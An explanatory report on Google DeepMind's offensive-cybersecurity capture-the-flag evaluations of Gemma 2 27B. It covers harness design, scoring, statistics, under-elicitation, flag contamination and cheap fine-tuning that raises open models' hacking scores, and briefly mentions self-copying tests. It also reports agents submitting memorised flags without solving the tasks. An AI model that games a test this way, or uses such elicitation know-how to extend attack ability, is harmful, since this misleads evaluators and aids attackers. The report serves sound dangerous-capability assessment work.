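# Gemma 2's scores on offensive-cybersecurity tests and what they show

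## Gemma 2 and the hacking tests it was given

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested Gemma 2 27B, a language model that anyone can download, on three sets of hacking exercises. The model solved 34 of the 76 easy exercises, 1 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 13 hard ones.

Gemma 2 is a family of text-only language models that Google built from the same research as Gemini, its larger commercial family. It comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior). Google released the two larger models in June 2024 and the smallest on 31 July, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024). All three have open weights, meaning Google publishes the parameters so that users can run or retrain the models without going through Google. Google's model card,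 *Gemma* (2024), mentions laptops, desktops and private cloud accounts as places to run them.

Testing before release matters more when a model's weights are open. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add filters after launch or cut off a customer who misuses it. Neither works once the weights are on other people's machines. In the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the models, Google DeepMind's researchers concede that an irreversible release carries some inherent risk, but they expected this one to have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models were already in circulation. That argument rests on the alternatives open to an attacker, so it doesn't depend on Gemma 2's scores.

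The hacking scores come from the part of the report on "assurance evaluations", which the team ran to understand what harm the models could do, focusing on capabilities relevant to extreme risks. The team also tested whether the model could spot vulnerable code, what it knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, how well it could persuade people, and whether it could copy itself to other machines and acquire the computing power to keep running there. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a newer commercial family from Google DeepMind, describes the company's assurance evaluations as internal but "arms-length". Staff outside the development team run them to inform the decision on release, and the developers see the main findings but not the individual prompts, so that they cannot tune a model to the test. Gemma 2's evaluations were presumably run in a similar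 way.

The hacking tests were run only on the instruction-tuned version of the 27-billion-parameter model, which was trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. There are no corresponding scores for the 2B and 9B models.

### How a model plays capture the flag

All three sets consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver must break into or analyse a prepared system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. People have long used such puzzles for competitions and teaching. They suit the testing of language models because an answer either matches the flag or doesn't, so nobody has to judge its quality.

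A language model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in a harness, a program that gives the model its prompts and tools, runs its commands and decides how many turns it gets. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, built the harness and the challenge set behind DeepMind's easy suite. Each of their tasks has three parts: an instruction, some files to work on, and the flag, which the model does not see. The harness copies the files into a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that a tester can wipe and restart. (The sealing matters. A command that deletes the wrong directory, say, would do lasting damage on a real machine.)

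The run then goes as follows:

1. The model receives the task text. In the version by Yang and colleagues it learns that it is an expert CTF player working in a folder on an ordinary Linux machine, and what format the flag will have.
2. It replies with a single command for the machine's terminal.
3. The harness runs the command and sends back whatever the machine prints.
4. The model reads the output and issues its next command, and so on round the loop.
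5. When it thinks it has found the flag, it submits a string, and the harness compares that string with the stored one.

Harnesses handle wrong answers differently. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), which tests small models on the same challenges, lets the model revise its approach and try again, or give up. Earlier commands and outputs go back into the model's input at each turn. Gemma 2's input holds only 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a long output can leave too little room for the rest of the run unless the harness shortens it.

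Yang and colleagues also state the loop formally, as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard description of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can see only in part. Given an instruction $u$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at step $t$. The machine moves from its current state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, here the printed output. The run ends when the agent submits, at which point it earns a reward

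$$r = \mathcal{R}(s_T, \text{submit}) \in [0, 1],$$

where $s_T$ is the state at the end and 1 means that the task is complete. The success rate is the share of runs with $r = 1$. Some of the other tasks in *InterCode* give partial credit along the way, for example for altering the right file in the wrong manner. A flag leaves no room for that. A model that does nine tenths of the work on a challenge and then gets stuck scores the same as one that never made a sensible move.

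The benchmark paper illustrates all this with a run by OpenAI's GPT-4. The model has a disk image, which is a complete copy of a computer's drive in one file, and a hint in the task text that a certain free forensics toolkit might be useful. GPT-4 installs the toolkit and uses it to check how the drive is divided up, finding one Linux partition and a lot of unallocated space. It lists the files at the top of that partition but doesn't find the text file expected to contain the flag. It repeats the listing with all subfolders included, in case the file is deeper in the folder tree. This produces far too much output to read through, so GPT-4 filters the listing by the file's name, gets the file's index number, and uses it to print the contents. The flag is in a visual format instead of plain text, but GPT-4 reads it correctly and submits it.

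Two features of the example are relevant to interpreting the scores. First, GPT-4 searches a disk, as an investigator might, and doesn't attack anything, so the Gemma Team's summary of a CTF challenge as "hacking into a simulated server" fits some of the tasks better than others. Second, GPT-4 needed the hint. Yang and colleagues report that without it, GPT-4 followed a wrong line of reasoning and failed.

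A CTF score of this sort directly measures autonomy, which is what a model can do without human help, because no person helps the model between the time it receives the task text and the time its attempt is scored. Uplift is how much more a person can do, or how much more cheaply, with the model than without it. Inferring uplift from the score takes further argument.

### Where the three suites come from

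| Suite | Origin | Challenges used | Difficulty, as DeepMind labelled it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF, a practice site for school students | 76 of 100 | Easy: college student |
| In-house suite | Written at Google DeepMind | 13 | Medium: graduate student |
| Hack The Box suite | Based on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform | 13 | Hard: experienced cybersecurity professional |

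The labels in the last column come from *Gemini 2.5*. In the Gemma 2 report, the team says only that InterCode-CTF is the easier of the suites. DeepMind gives no solve rates or times for actual students or professionals alongside the labels, so the labels are best read as the testers' own judgement of difficulty.

That judgement is open to dispute at the lower end of the range. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes InterCode-CTF as a high-school-level benchmark, which is the level of the site that supplied the tasks. The 2026 study of small models puts the top of the range higher, at the level expected of a junior security professional. These descriptions can all be roughly right, since the tasks vary in difficulty and the set can be described by its typical task or its hardest. But the choice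 of description changes how the headline result sounds, since on Palisade's, Gemma 2 27B failed more than half of a set of high-school-level exercises.

The mix of subjects is also uneven. Turtayev and colleagues break the original 100 tasks down by category:

- 33 test general skills, such as finding one's way around a file system;
- 27 are reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its documentation;
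- 19 are cryptography and 15 forensics;
- 4 are binary exploitation, making a program misbehave through a flaw in it, and 2 are web exploitation.

So exploitation, which is probably what most people picture when they hear the word hacking, accounts for six tasks in a hundred.

The Gemma Team says it left out the InterCode-CTF challenges that need internet access "for security reasons". A model that can run arbitrary commands on a connected machine could in principle reach real systems. The team warns that its results are therefore not comparable with those others report for other models. Gemma 2's 34 out of 76 covers a different set of challenges from another laboratory's score out of 100.

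Internet access may not account for all 24 missing tasks. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade, who ran the benchmark with OpenAI's models, dropped only 15. Twelve of those needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required looking at a picture, and one had an incorrect stored flag because its website had changed. They report that DeepMind excluded all 15 and seven more. At least one of the seven involves a live website, which Palisade could use and DeepMind could not, so DeepMind's rule against internet access explains some of the difference. The counts are still inconsistent, because 22 exclusions would leave 78 tasks, whereas Turtayev and colleagues say DeepMind's earlier testing used 81 and the Gemma 2 report has 76. The Gemma Team does not list the tasks it dropped.

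Three exploitation tasks remained after Palisade's exclusions. If DeepMind's 76 tasks also exclude everything Palisade dropped, the easy suite contained at most three exploitation tasks, and a model could do quite well on it without exploiting anything.

The Gemma Team points to a public code repository for the in-house challenges and describes the Hack The Box material in a few words. The main caveat for both suites is their small size. With 13 challenges each, one more success raises the score by almost eight percentage points, compared with a little over one point in the easy suite.

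### When a challenge counts as solved

Language models' answers are partly random, so the same model can solve a challenge on one run and fail it on the next. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind counts a challenge from the same three suites as solved if at least one of $N$ attempts captures the flag.

This is a generous rule. If a model has probability $p$ of success on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the challenge ends up in the solved column is

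$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

A model that succeeds one time in twenty ($p = 0.05$) has about a 23% chance of getting credit with 5 attempts and about a 79% chance with 30. The rule therefore measures what a model can do at its best and gives little information about its reliability. This has some merit in a safety test, since an attacker with the weights on their own machine can also run the model repeatedly.

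Repeated attempts help more on some tasks than on others, because a model that lacks the knowledge a task requires will lack it on every attempt. The overall gain can still be large. When Turtayev and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each task instead of one, with the same simple harness, its score rose from 26 to 43 out of 85.

$N$ also affects how much can be concluded from failures. If a model fails a challenge on all 30 attempts, one can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 10%. If there were only 5 attempts and it failed them all, the same confidence level only puts the rate below about 45%, which doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

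DeepMind is not entirely clear about which of these situations applies, even for the Gemini models. The main text of *Gemini 2.5* reports between 10 and 50 attempts, depending on the suite, and this range also covers a newer set of challenges. The caption to the results for the three older suites reports between 5 and 30, depending on the challenge's complexity.

The safety section of the Gemma 2 report gives no $N$ and does not spell out the scoring rule. For the full method, it refers readers to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a paper that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2024. The one-success rule probably applied to Gemma 2 as well, since the laboratory and the suites are the same. But readers cannot tell from the report alone whether Gemma 2 had five attempts or thirty at each of the 42 easy challenges it failed.

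## What Gemma 2 scored, and how Gemini models compare

The *Gemma 2* paper lists Gemma 2 27B's scores beside those of three other Google models. CodeGemma 1 7B is a smaller programming model from the first Gemma generation. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest of the original Gemini models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro belongs to the next generation. The last row below comes from *Gemini 2.5*, published a year after *Gemma 2*.

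| Model | InterCode-CTF (easy) | In-house suite (medium) | Hack The Box suite (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 1 7B | 12/76 | 0/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28/76 | 3/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34/76 | 1/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62/76 | 4/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 |

DeepMind may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro under different conditions from the other models. The harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted it to think about its plans and adjust them, and let it run terminal commands and Python scripts. Gemma 2's harness and number of attempts are unknown, so some of the gap between the scores in the last row and the others could come from the testing rather than the models.

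The team reports a significant increase in capability over CodeGemma on InterCode-CTF, and calls Gemma 2 "unsurprisingly much less capable" than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It doesn't compare Gemma 2 with Ultra directly. But when discussing whether models can copy themselves to other machines, the team writes that Gemma 2 gets further than Ultra, "similarly to offensive cybersecurity", so it evidently thought Gemma 2 was the better hacker. The scores on the easy suite support that view, but those on the in-house suite favor Ultra.

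The CodeGemma comparison is also hard to interpret, because the jump from 12 to 34 reflects several differences at once. Gemma 2 27B has about four times as many parameters as CodeGemma, comes from a newer generation and is a general model, whereas CodeGemma specialises in code. A score for Gemma 2 9B, which is much closer in size to CodeGemma, would have been easier to compare.

Whether the gap in hacking scores was surprising depends on which other scores one had seen. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, Gemma 2 27B had a rating of 1218 and the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had 1261. Under the usual interpretation, this means people would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. The gap in programming was wider. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 20.4 for Gemma 2 27B and 34.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench,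 a set of coding problems. Someone who had seen only the Chatbot Arena ratings would probably have underestimated the gap in hacking.

### How much the counts can bear

The Gemma Team gives no margins of error for the hacking scores. The intervals and p-values below are this report's own calculations from the published counts.

One can treat 34 out of 76 as an estimate of the share that Gemma 2 would solve of a much larger pool of similar challenges. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around such an estimate. If a model solves a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ challenges, the interval runs between

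$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. On the easy suite this gives:

| Model | Share solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 1 7B | 16% | 9–26% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 37% | 27–48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45% | 34–56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 71–89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 91–99% |

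Both of DeepMind's stated comparisons hold on this suite, since Gemma 2's interval lies entirely above CodeGemma's and entirely below Gemini 1.5 Pro's. But most of Gemma 2's interval overlaps with Ultra's, and if those two models were equally able, a gap of six or more challenges would still occur about 40% of the time.

The in-house suite is too small to separate Gemma 2 even from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows why. Gemma 2 solved 1 challenge and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 4, which makes 5 successes in 26 tries. Suppose the models were equally good and chance alone decided how those 5 successes fell between them. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

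$$\frac{2\left[\binom{13}{0}\binom{13}{5} + \binom{13}{1}\binom{13}{4}\right]}{\binom{26}{5}} = \frac{2\,(1287 + 9295)}{65780} \approx 0.32.$$

So a gap like this would appear about one time in three even if the models had equal ability. For Ultra's 3 successes against Gemma 2's 1, the probability is about 0.59. Since Gemma 2 had only one success, another model would have to solve at least seven of the 13 for the probability to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11, well above that minimum, though the doubt about test conditions still applies.

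The first four models all scored zero on the Hack The Box suite, so these results can't rank them. With only 13 challenges, the zeros are also limited evidence of how weak the models are. A model able to solve a quarter of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 2% of the time ($0.75^{13} \approx 0.024$), so a 95% interval for zero out of 13 reaches up to about 25%. A model able to solve one in ten would fail all 13 about a quarter of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's single success is also too few to distinguish it from the models that scored zero.

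These calculations make some assumptions that may not hold:

- They assume that each model had the same number of attempts. If the one-success rule applied, a model with more tries had an advantage that the intervals ignore.
- They assume that the challenges are independent. If several of them turn on the same trick, a model will tend to solve or fail them together, and 76 challenges then carry less information than the number suggests.
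- They imagine the challenges as a random draw from some larger pool. The testers in fact used most of the tasks in InterCode-CTF. Anyone who cares only about these particular 76 has less uncertainty to worry about, because only the randomness of the runs remains.

In principle, a better test is to compare the models challenge by challenge, since all the models in the Gemma 2 report presumably faced the same ones. One could set aside the challenges that both Gemma 2 and Ultra solved or both failed, and compare the number that only Gemma 2 solved, $b$, with the number that only Ultra solved, $c$. The scores tell us that $b - c = 6$, but the result depends heavily on the values of $b$ and $c$ themselves. If Gemma 2 solved everything that Ultra did plus six more, then $b = 6$ and $c = 0$, and the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.03$, which would be fair evidence that Gemma 2 is better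 at this sort of task. If one challenge went the other way ($b = 7$, $c = 1$), the p-value would rise to 0.07. With $b = 20$ and $c = 14$, it would be around 0.4. Working out the actual p-value would require the results for each challenge, which the Gemma Team didn't include in its report.

The missing details matter much less for the other comparisons. On the easy suite, the p-values for Gemma 2's differences from CodeGemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro stay below 0.01 even if the models solved as few of the same challenges as their totals allow. On the in-house suite, even a paired test wouldn't make the difference from Gemini 1.5 Pro statistically significant. The lowest possible p-value is 0.25, which occurs if the Gemini model solved Gemma 2's one challenge and three others.

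The self-copying tests add a little evidence on how Gemma 2 compares with Ultra. They consist of ten challenges, such as setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server, which the testers divided into 45 milestones. Ultra reached 16 milestones, Gemma 2 reached 22 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 25. DeepMind also estimated how many bits of information an expert would have to supply for each model to finish all the tasks. Fewer bits is better, and the models ranked in the same order, with 13,026 for Ultra, 12,462 for Gemma 2 and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These tasks require some of the same skills as the hacking exercises, so the results make it somewhat more likely that Gemma 2 is ahead of Ultra. But the order of the two models remains unsettled, because the milestones come from only ten challenges, none of the three models completed a whole challenge, and Ultra did better on the in-house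 suite.

### Finding flaws in code

The Gemma Team tested the narrower skill of recognising vulnerable code with multiple-choice questions from several datasets. The scores are accuracies, and a dash marks a test for which the report has no figure.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 63% | 60% | – |
| PrimeVul Paired | 50% | 51% | – |
| DiverseVul | 57% | 58% | 54% |
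| SPI | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| SecretPatch | 72% | 67% | 74% |

The team describes Gemma 2's performance as close to chance on PrimeVul, DiverseVul and SPI, and as similar to Ultra's on SecretPatch. A score of 63% can be close to chance if the right answers are unevenly split. For example, if 60% of the code samples in a set were harmless, a model could score 60% by calling every sample harmless. The team gives neither the balance of answers nor the number of questions, so readers can't check its description. The number of questions also affects whether small differences in score are meaningful. An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way with 1,000 questions, and about ten with 100.

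Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82% of the easy CTF challenges, nearly twice as many as Gemma 2, but it has no consistent lead in spotting vulnerable code. It is three points behind on PrimeVul and five behind on SecretPatch. One explanation is that these questions were too hard for all three models to reveal much difference in ability. Another is that the easy CTF suite rewards other skills, such as navigating a file system and decoding data. Both may be true, and the small number of exploitation tasks in InterCode-CTF fits the second explanation.

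### The missing scores

Google's model card has no hacking scores for the 2B and 9B models either. Its table of ordinary safety benchmarks, such as tests for toxic language and social bias, covers all three sizes, but its table of dangerous capabilities covers only the 27B model.

The 27B model's CTF scores are probably a rough upper limit for the Gemma 2 family, since the smaller models are worse at programming. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the Gemma Team reports that before instruction tuning the 27B model scored 51.8%, the 9B 40.2% and the 2B 20.1%. The CTF scores don't show how much worse the 9B model would do at hacking, which would interest anyone worried about misuse on cheap hardware.

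The lack of error bars on the hacking scores is harder to excuse because the team gives margins for other results in the same report. The Chatbot Arena ratings have 95% intervals. In the persuasion experiment, where Gemma 2 talked people into donating part of a £20 bonus to charity, the average donation is given as £3.72, plus or minus £1.07. The hacking scores, based on as few as 13 challenges, are given only as counts and percentages.

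### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Since Gemma 2, Google DeepMind has released two more generations of the main Gemma family, and their technical reports contain less about hacking than Gemma 2's does.

Gemma 3 came out in March 2025. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes only one test of an extreme risk, which measured the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The Gemma Team ran this test because Gemma 3 had become better at science and mathematics, and judged the models' knowledge to be low. *Introducing Gemma 3*, the launch announcement (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025), also mentions misuse testing only for harmful substances, and says the general policy is to match the intensity of testing to a model's capabilities.

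The team says it did less testing because a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, so it kept in-depth assessments for models that might present a heightened risk. This is reasonable when the stronger model fails a test, since the weaker one will very likely fail it too, but it doesn't help when the stronger model passes. *Gemini 2.5* reports that scores on InterCode-CTF and the in-house suite changed little between the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, which means that Gemini 2.0 was already solving most of those challenges. Its results therefore don't show how many Gemma 3 could solve. Only the Hack The Box suite, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one challenge, gives that kind of assurance about Gemma 3.

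The team's other comparisons suggest that Gemma 3 27B would have beaten Gemma 2. The team describes Gemma 3 27B as comparable across benchmarks to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 62 of the 76 easy challenges. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma 3 27B scored 29.7, closer to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 34.2 than to Gemma 2's 20.4. It can also take in 128,000 tokens at once, sixteen times as many as Gemma 2, which should help with long terminal output. As a rough guess, it would have scored between 34 and 62 on the easy suite.

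Gemma 4 followed in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, modification or redistribution (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that the Gemma Team upholds the commitments in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. DeepMind may well have run CTF challenges on Gemma 4, since its tests of Gemini 2.5 under that framework included some. But the report contains no CTF scores or other measure of offensive hacking ability. Its safety results concern content, and show that the models rarely broke Google's rules on things like hate speech and dangerous instructions, even with safety filters switched off. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page has a short paragraph on security protocols but no hacking results.

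A low rate of rule-breaking shows how a model responds to requests for forbidden material, not how well it could attack a computer if it tried. That ability has probably grown. The closest thing to a CTF harness in the Gemma 4 report is Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks on which Gemma 3 27B scored 4.0 and Gemma 4 31B scored 36.0. On a recent version of LiveCodeBench, the same two models scored 29.1 and 80.0. Gemma 2's 34 out of 76 is therefore a poor guide to what the newest Gemma models can do. Because their weights are open, outside researchers can test them on the public InterCode-CTF challenges without waiting for DeepMind.

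## Whether the low scores understate the model's ability

A model can fail a hacking exercise because it lacks the skill or because the test setup limits it. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reviewed the logs of their own InterCode-CTF runs and saw that models often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, which counts as a failure. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and poor elicitation makes a score too low. Gemma 2's 42 failures on the easy suite might therefore reflect DeepMind's setup as well as the model.

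### How far a better harness can move a score

Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks with ordinary prompting, some extra tools and up to five attempts per task. Earlier, the benchmark's creators had reported 40 out of 100 for GPT-4, and DeepMind had reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0.

Those studies used different models as well as different harnesses, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the jump from 24 to 81. Results for GPT-4o alone give a clearer comparison. In Palisade's basic harness, it solved 26 tasks (31%) with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. It could issue only ten commands per task and see only its last five, with each output cut off at 500 characters. In the improved harness, it solved 79 (93%) with five attempts. Most of the gain from 26 to 79 came from the harness rather than the extra attempts, since GPT-4o solved only 43 tasks in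 the basic harness even with twice as many attempts.

GPT-4, the older model, gained somewhat less from repetition, going from 40 to 53. It also beat GPT-4o in the basic harness, so a crude setup may rank models in the wrong order as well as lower their scores. Palisade didn't report GPT-4's score in the improved harness, so we can't check whether the order would change.

The improved harness had the model write out its reasoning before each command. It also showed the model its full history, with up to 3,500 characters per output, and allowed 30 turns. OpenAI's o1-preview drew up a plan partway through, which brought the total from 79 to 81. To find out which parts mattered, the team changed one thing at a time:

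| Change to the best setup | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, replaces GPT-4o for reasoning and commands | 71 |
| Model no longer has to put its commands in a fixed format | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |

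The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, caused the largest loss, so ability still matters in a good harness. But GPT-4o-mini's 71 is far above the 43 that GPT-4o scored in the basic harness with twice as many attempts, although GPT-4o-mini had o1-preview's plans to follow. The losses of two to four tasks are small enough to be due to chance.

### Smaller models don't always benefit

Palisade's work followed a similar result from Google. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of the company's Project Zero security team, built a harness called Naptime and ran it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta. Meta had given each model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would exploit or crash the program. The model had to answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Naptime let the model browse the code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and try again.

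Palisade summarises the outcome as a rise from 5% to 100% on one category of test and from 24% to 76% on another. The full results for the first category show how much depended on the model:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
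| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |

(The 5% is Meta's own figure for GPT-4 Turbo. Google's rerun gave 2%.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the harness. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain several tool calls correctly to benefit, which smaller models have difficulty doing reliably. The smaller models were also held back by the prompt, which left out that the task was to exploit a flaw in the program. When the researchers added one sentence stating this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

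Naptime's effect in the second category is smaller than the headline rise from 24% to 76%. Those are the best scores before and after, and they come from different models. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 76%, had scored 16% in Meta's paper. Part of its gain came from new crash-detection software, which doubled its score to 32% on one attempt even with the original prompt. Some of the problems also had an unintended easy solution. With that removed and 20 attempts allowed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with the original prompt and 55% with Naptime. That 23-point gain is still large, but it is less than half the headline gain of 52 points.

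### What carries over to Gemma 2

Palisade tested only OpenAI's models, and Project Zero reported results only for models from OpenAI and Google's Gemini family. Their work shows that the test setup can greatly affect scores, but not what Gemma 2 would have scored with a better setup.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are some evidence that DeepMind's harness was decent. It solved most of the easy challenges, presumably in the same harness, so the harness didn't limit every model to a score near Gemma 2's. But a harness that works well for a large model may work badly for a small one, as the episode with Gemini 1.5 Flash shows.

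Gemma 2 also couldn't have used Palisade's best setup without changes. At about four characters per token, an output of 3,500 characters takes up roughly 900 tokens, so nine or ten such outputs would fill Gemma 2's window of 8,192 tokens well before the thirtieth turn. Adapting the setup would require shortening or summarising the history, which would probably lose some of the benefit on tasks with long outputs.

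DeepMind's own figures give a small example of scores shifting between tests. Turtayev and colleagues cite 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0 from DeepMind's paper of March 2024, without saying which size of model. DeepMind's later results, which include Gemma 2's score, list Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 28 out of 76. If both figures are for Ultra and the 76 tasks are a subset of the 81, Ultra must have solved at least four tasks that it had failed before, because dropping tasks can't raise the number solved. A new harness, more attempts or luck could each account for that, but DeepMind doesn't state a reason. (A reference mark follows the 28 in its table, but no matching note explains it.) Gemma 2 leads Ultra by only six tasks on this suite, so a shift of four or more would make the comparison between them less reliable.

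### Flags a model may remember

The InterCode-CTF scores could also overstate the model's ability if its training data included flags or solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. The tasks come from a public website, and people post solutions to such puzzles online.

Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other tasks after getting stuck. To investigate, they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns for each. It got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which the researchers read as a sign that those tasks were simple, while the other two correct answers took longer. The seven include one task counted twice because the benchmark contains a duplicate. In another run, an agent working on one task visited a web address belonging to a second task and obtained the second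 task's flag.

The team couldn't settle the matter, but they think OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this may explain why GPT models started from a higher score than Gemini models. They still think the gains from better setups are real. That seems right for GPT-4o's rise from 26 to 79, since the model had the same training data in both harnesses, although more turns and attempts give it more chances to submit a memorized flag.

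DeepMind published no check of this kind with Gemma 2's hacking scores. Nine tasks would be over a quarter of Gemma 2's 34 successes, so contamination on that scale would matter. But nine would be an upper limit even for Palisade's agent if most of those tasks were easy enough to solve at a glance. Reading the record of each run is one way to tell whether a model remembered a flag or worked it out. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) applies this approach to six recent models and 240 challenges, some of them from InterCode-CTF, using two language models to judge the records.

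### What users can add after release

DeepMind can't recall Gemma 2's weights if someone later invents a better harness and gets a worrying score from the model. The score that matters for an open model is therefore the highest anyone will get from it for as long as people use it. Palisade's harness, whose code is public, appeared in December 2024, about six months after Gemma 2 27B.

Users can also retrain an open model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve such a model on a small budget, without outside knowledge or help from a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is slightly larger than Gemma 2 27B. In a standard harness, it solved an average of 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks in a single attempt. With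 eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, they raised that by more than 40%, to at least 81%, at a computing cost of less than $36.

Of the methods that produced large gains, having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure used the least compute. Giving it more attempts or more turns also helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because it tended to get stuck repeating the same command. The team also retrained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of tasks. The retrained version did better on the test tasks whether it had one attempt or several, but training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

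Two details limit what this implies for Gemma 2. First, the 58% is a single-attempt score, while the improved figure is based on success in any of several attempts. If DeepMind used its one-success rule on Gemma 2, the 34 already includes some of this gain. Second, repeated attempts require a target that the attacker can reset or copy, such as a file on the attacker's own machine. Wei and colleagues note that a login page prevents this kind of repetition if it locks after a few failures. They recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show that it has, which the Gemma 2 report doesn't do.

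Retraining does more when better models supply the examples. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, had two larger open-weight models work through a collection of 658 CTF challenges, and kept 486 successful runs. They then trained three sizes of Qwen3, a later Alibaba family, on those runs. The scores are percentages solved per attempt, before and after:

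| Model | InterCode-CTF (school level) | NYU CTF (university level) | Cybench (professional level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 53.8 | 0.8 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.0 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 |

The larger models gained more on InterCode-CTF, and the largest scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model that scored 81.3% in the same harness. The training set was also small, whereas an earlier project by some of the same researchers needed 9,464 runs to reach about the same InterCode-CTF score.

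It's less clear that Gemma 2 would respond as well. Qwen3 is newer, and retraining may bring out abilities that Gemma 2 doesn't have. Results from a Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), are also a reason for caution. Heckel tested models on easy machines from Hack The Box, the training platform behind DeepMind's hard suite. Three small open-weight models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, could not mount a meaningful attack on any of three targets. One had extra training on security material but struggled to follow instructions, which Heckel thinks was the main obstacle for earlier open models as well.

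Much larger open models did better. In 27 runs each against nine machines, GPT-4o broke in 17 times, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral 15 times, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 8 times. Heckel concludes that open models are now on par with proprietary ones at such attacks, which fits Mistral's model better than Meta's. The thesis includes no Gemma model, and Gemma 2 27B's size falls in the wide gap between the models that failed and those that succeeded.

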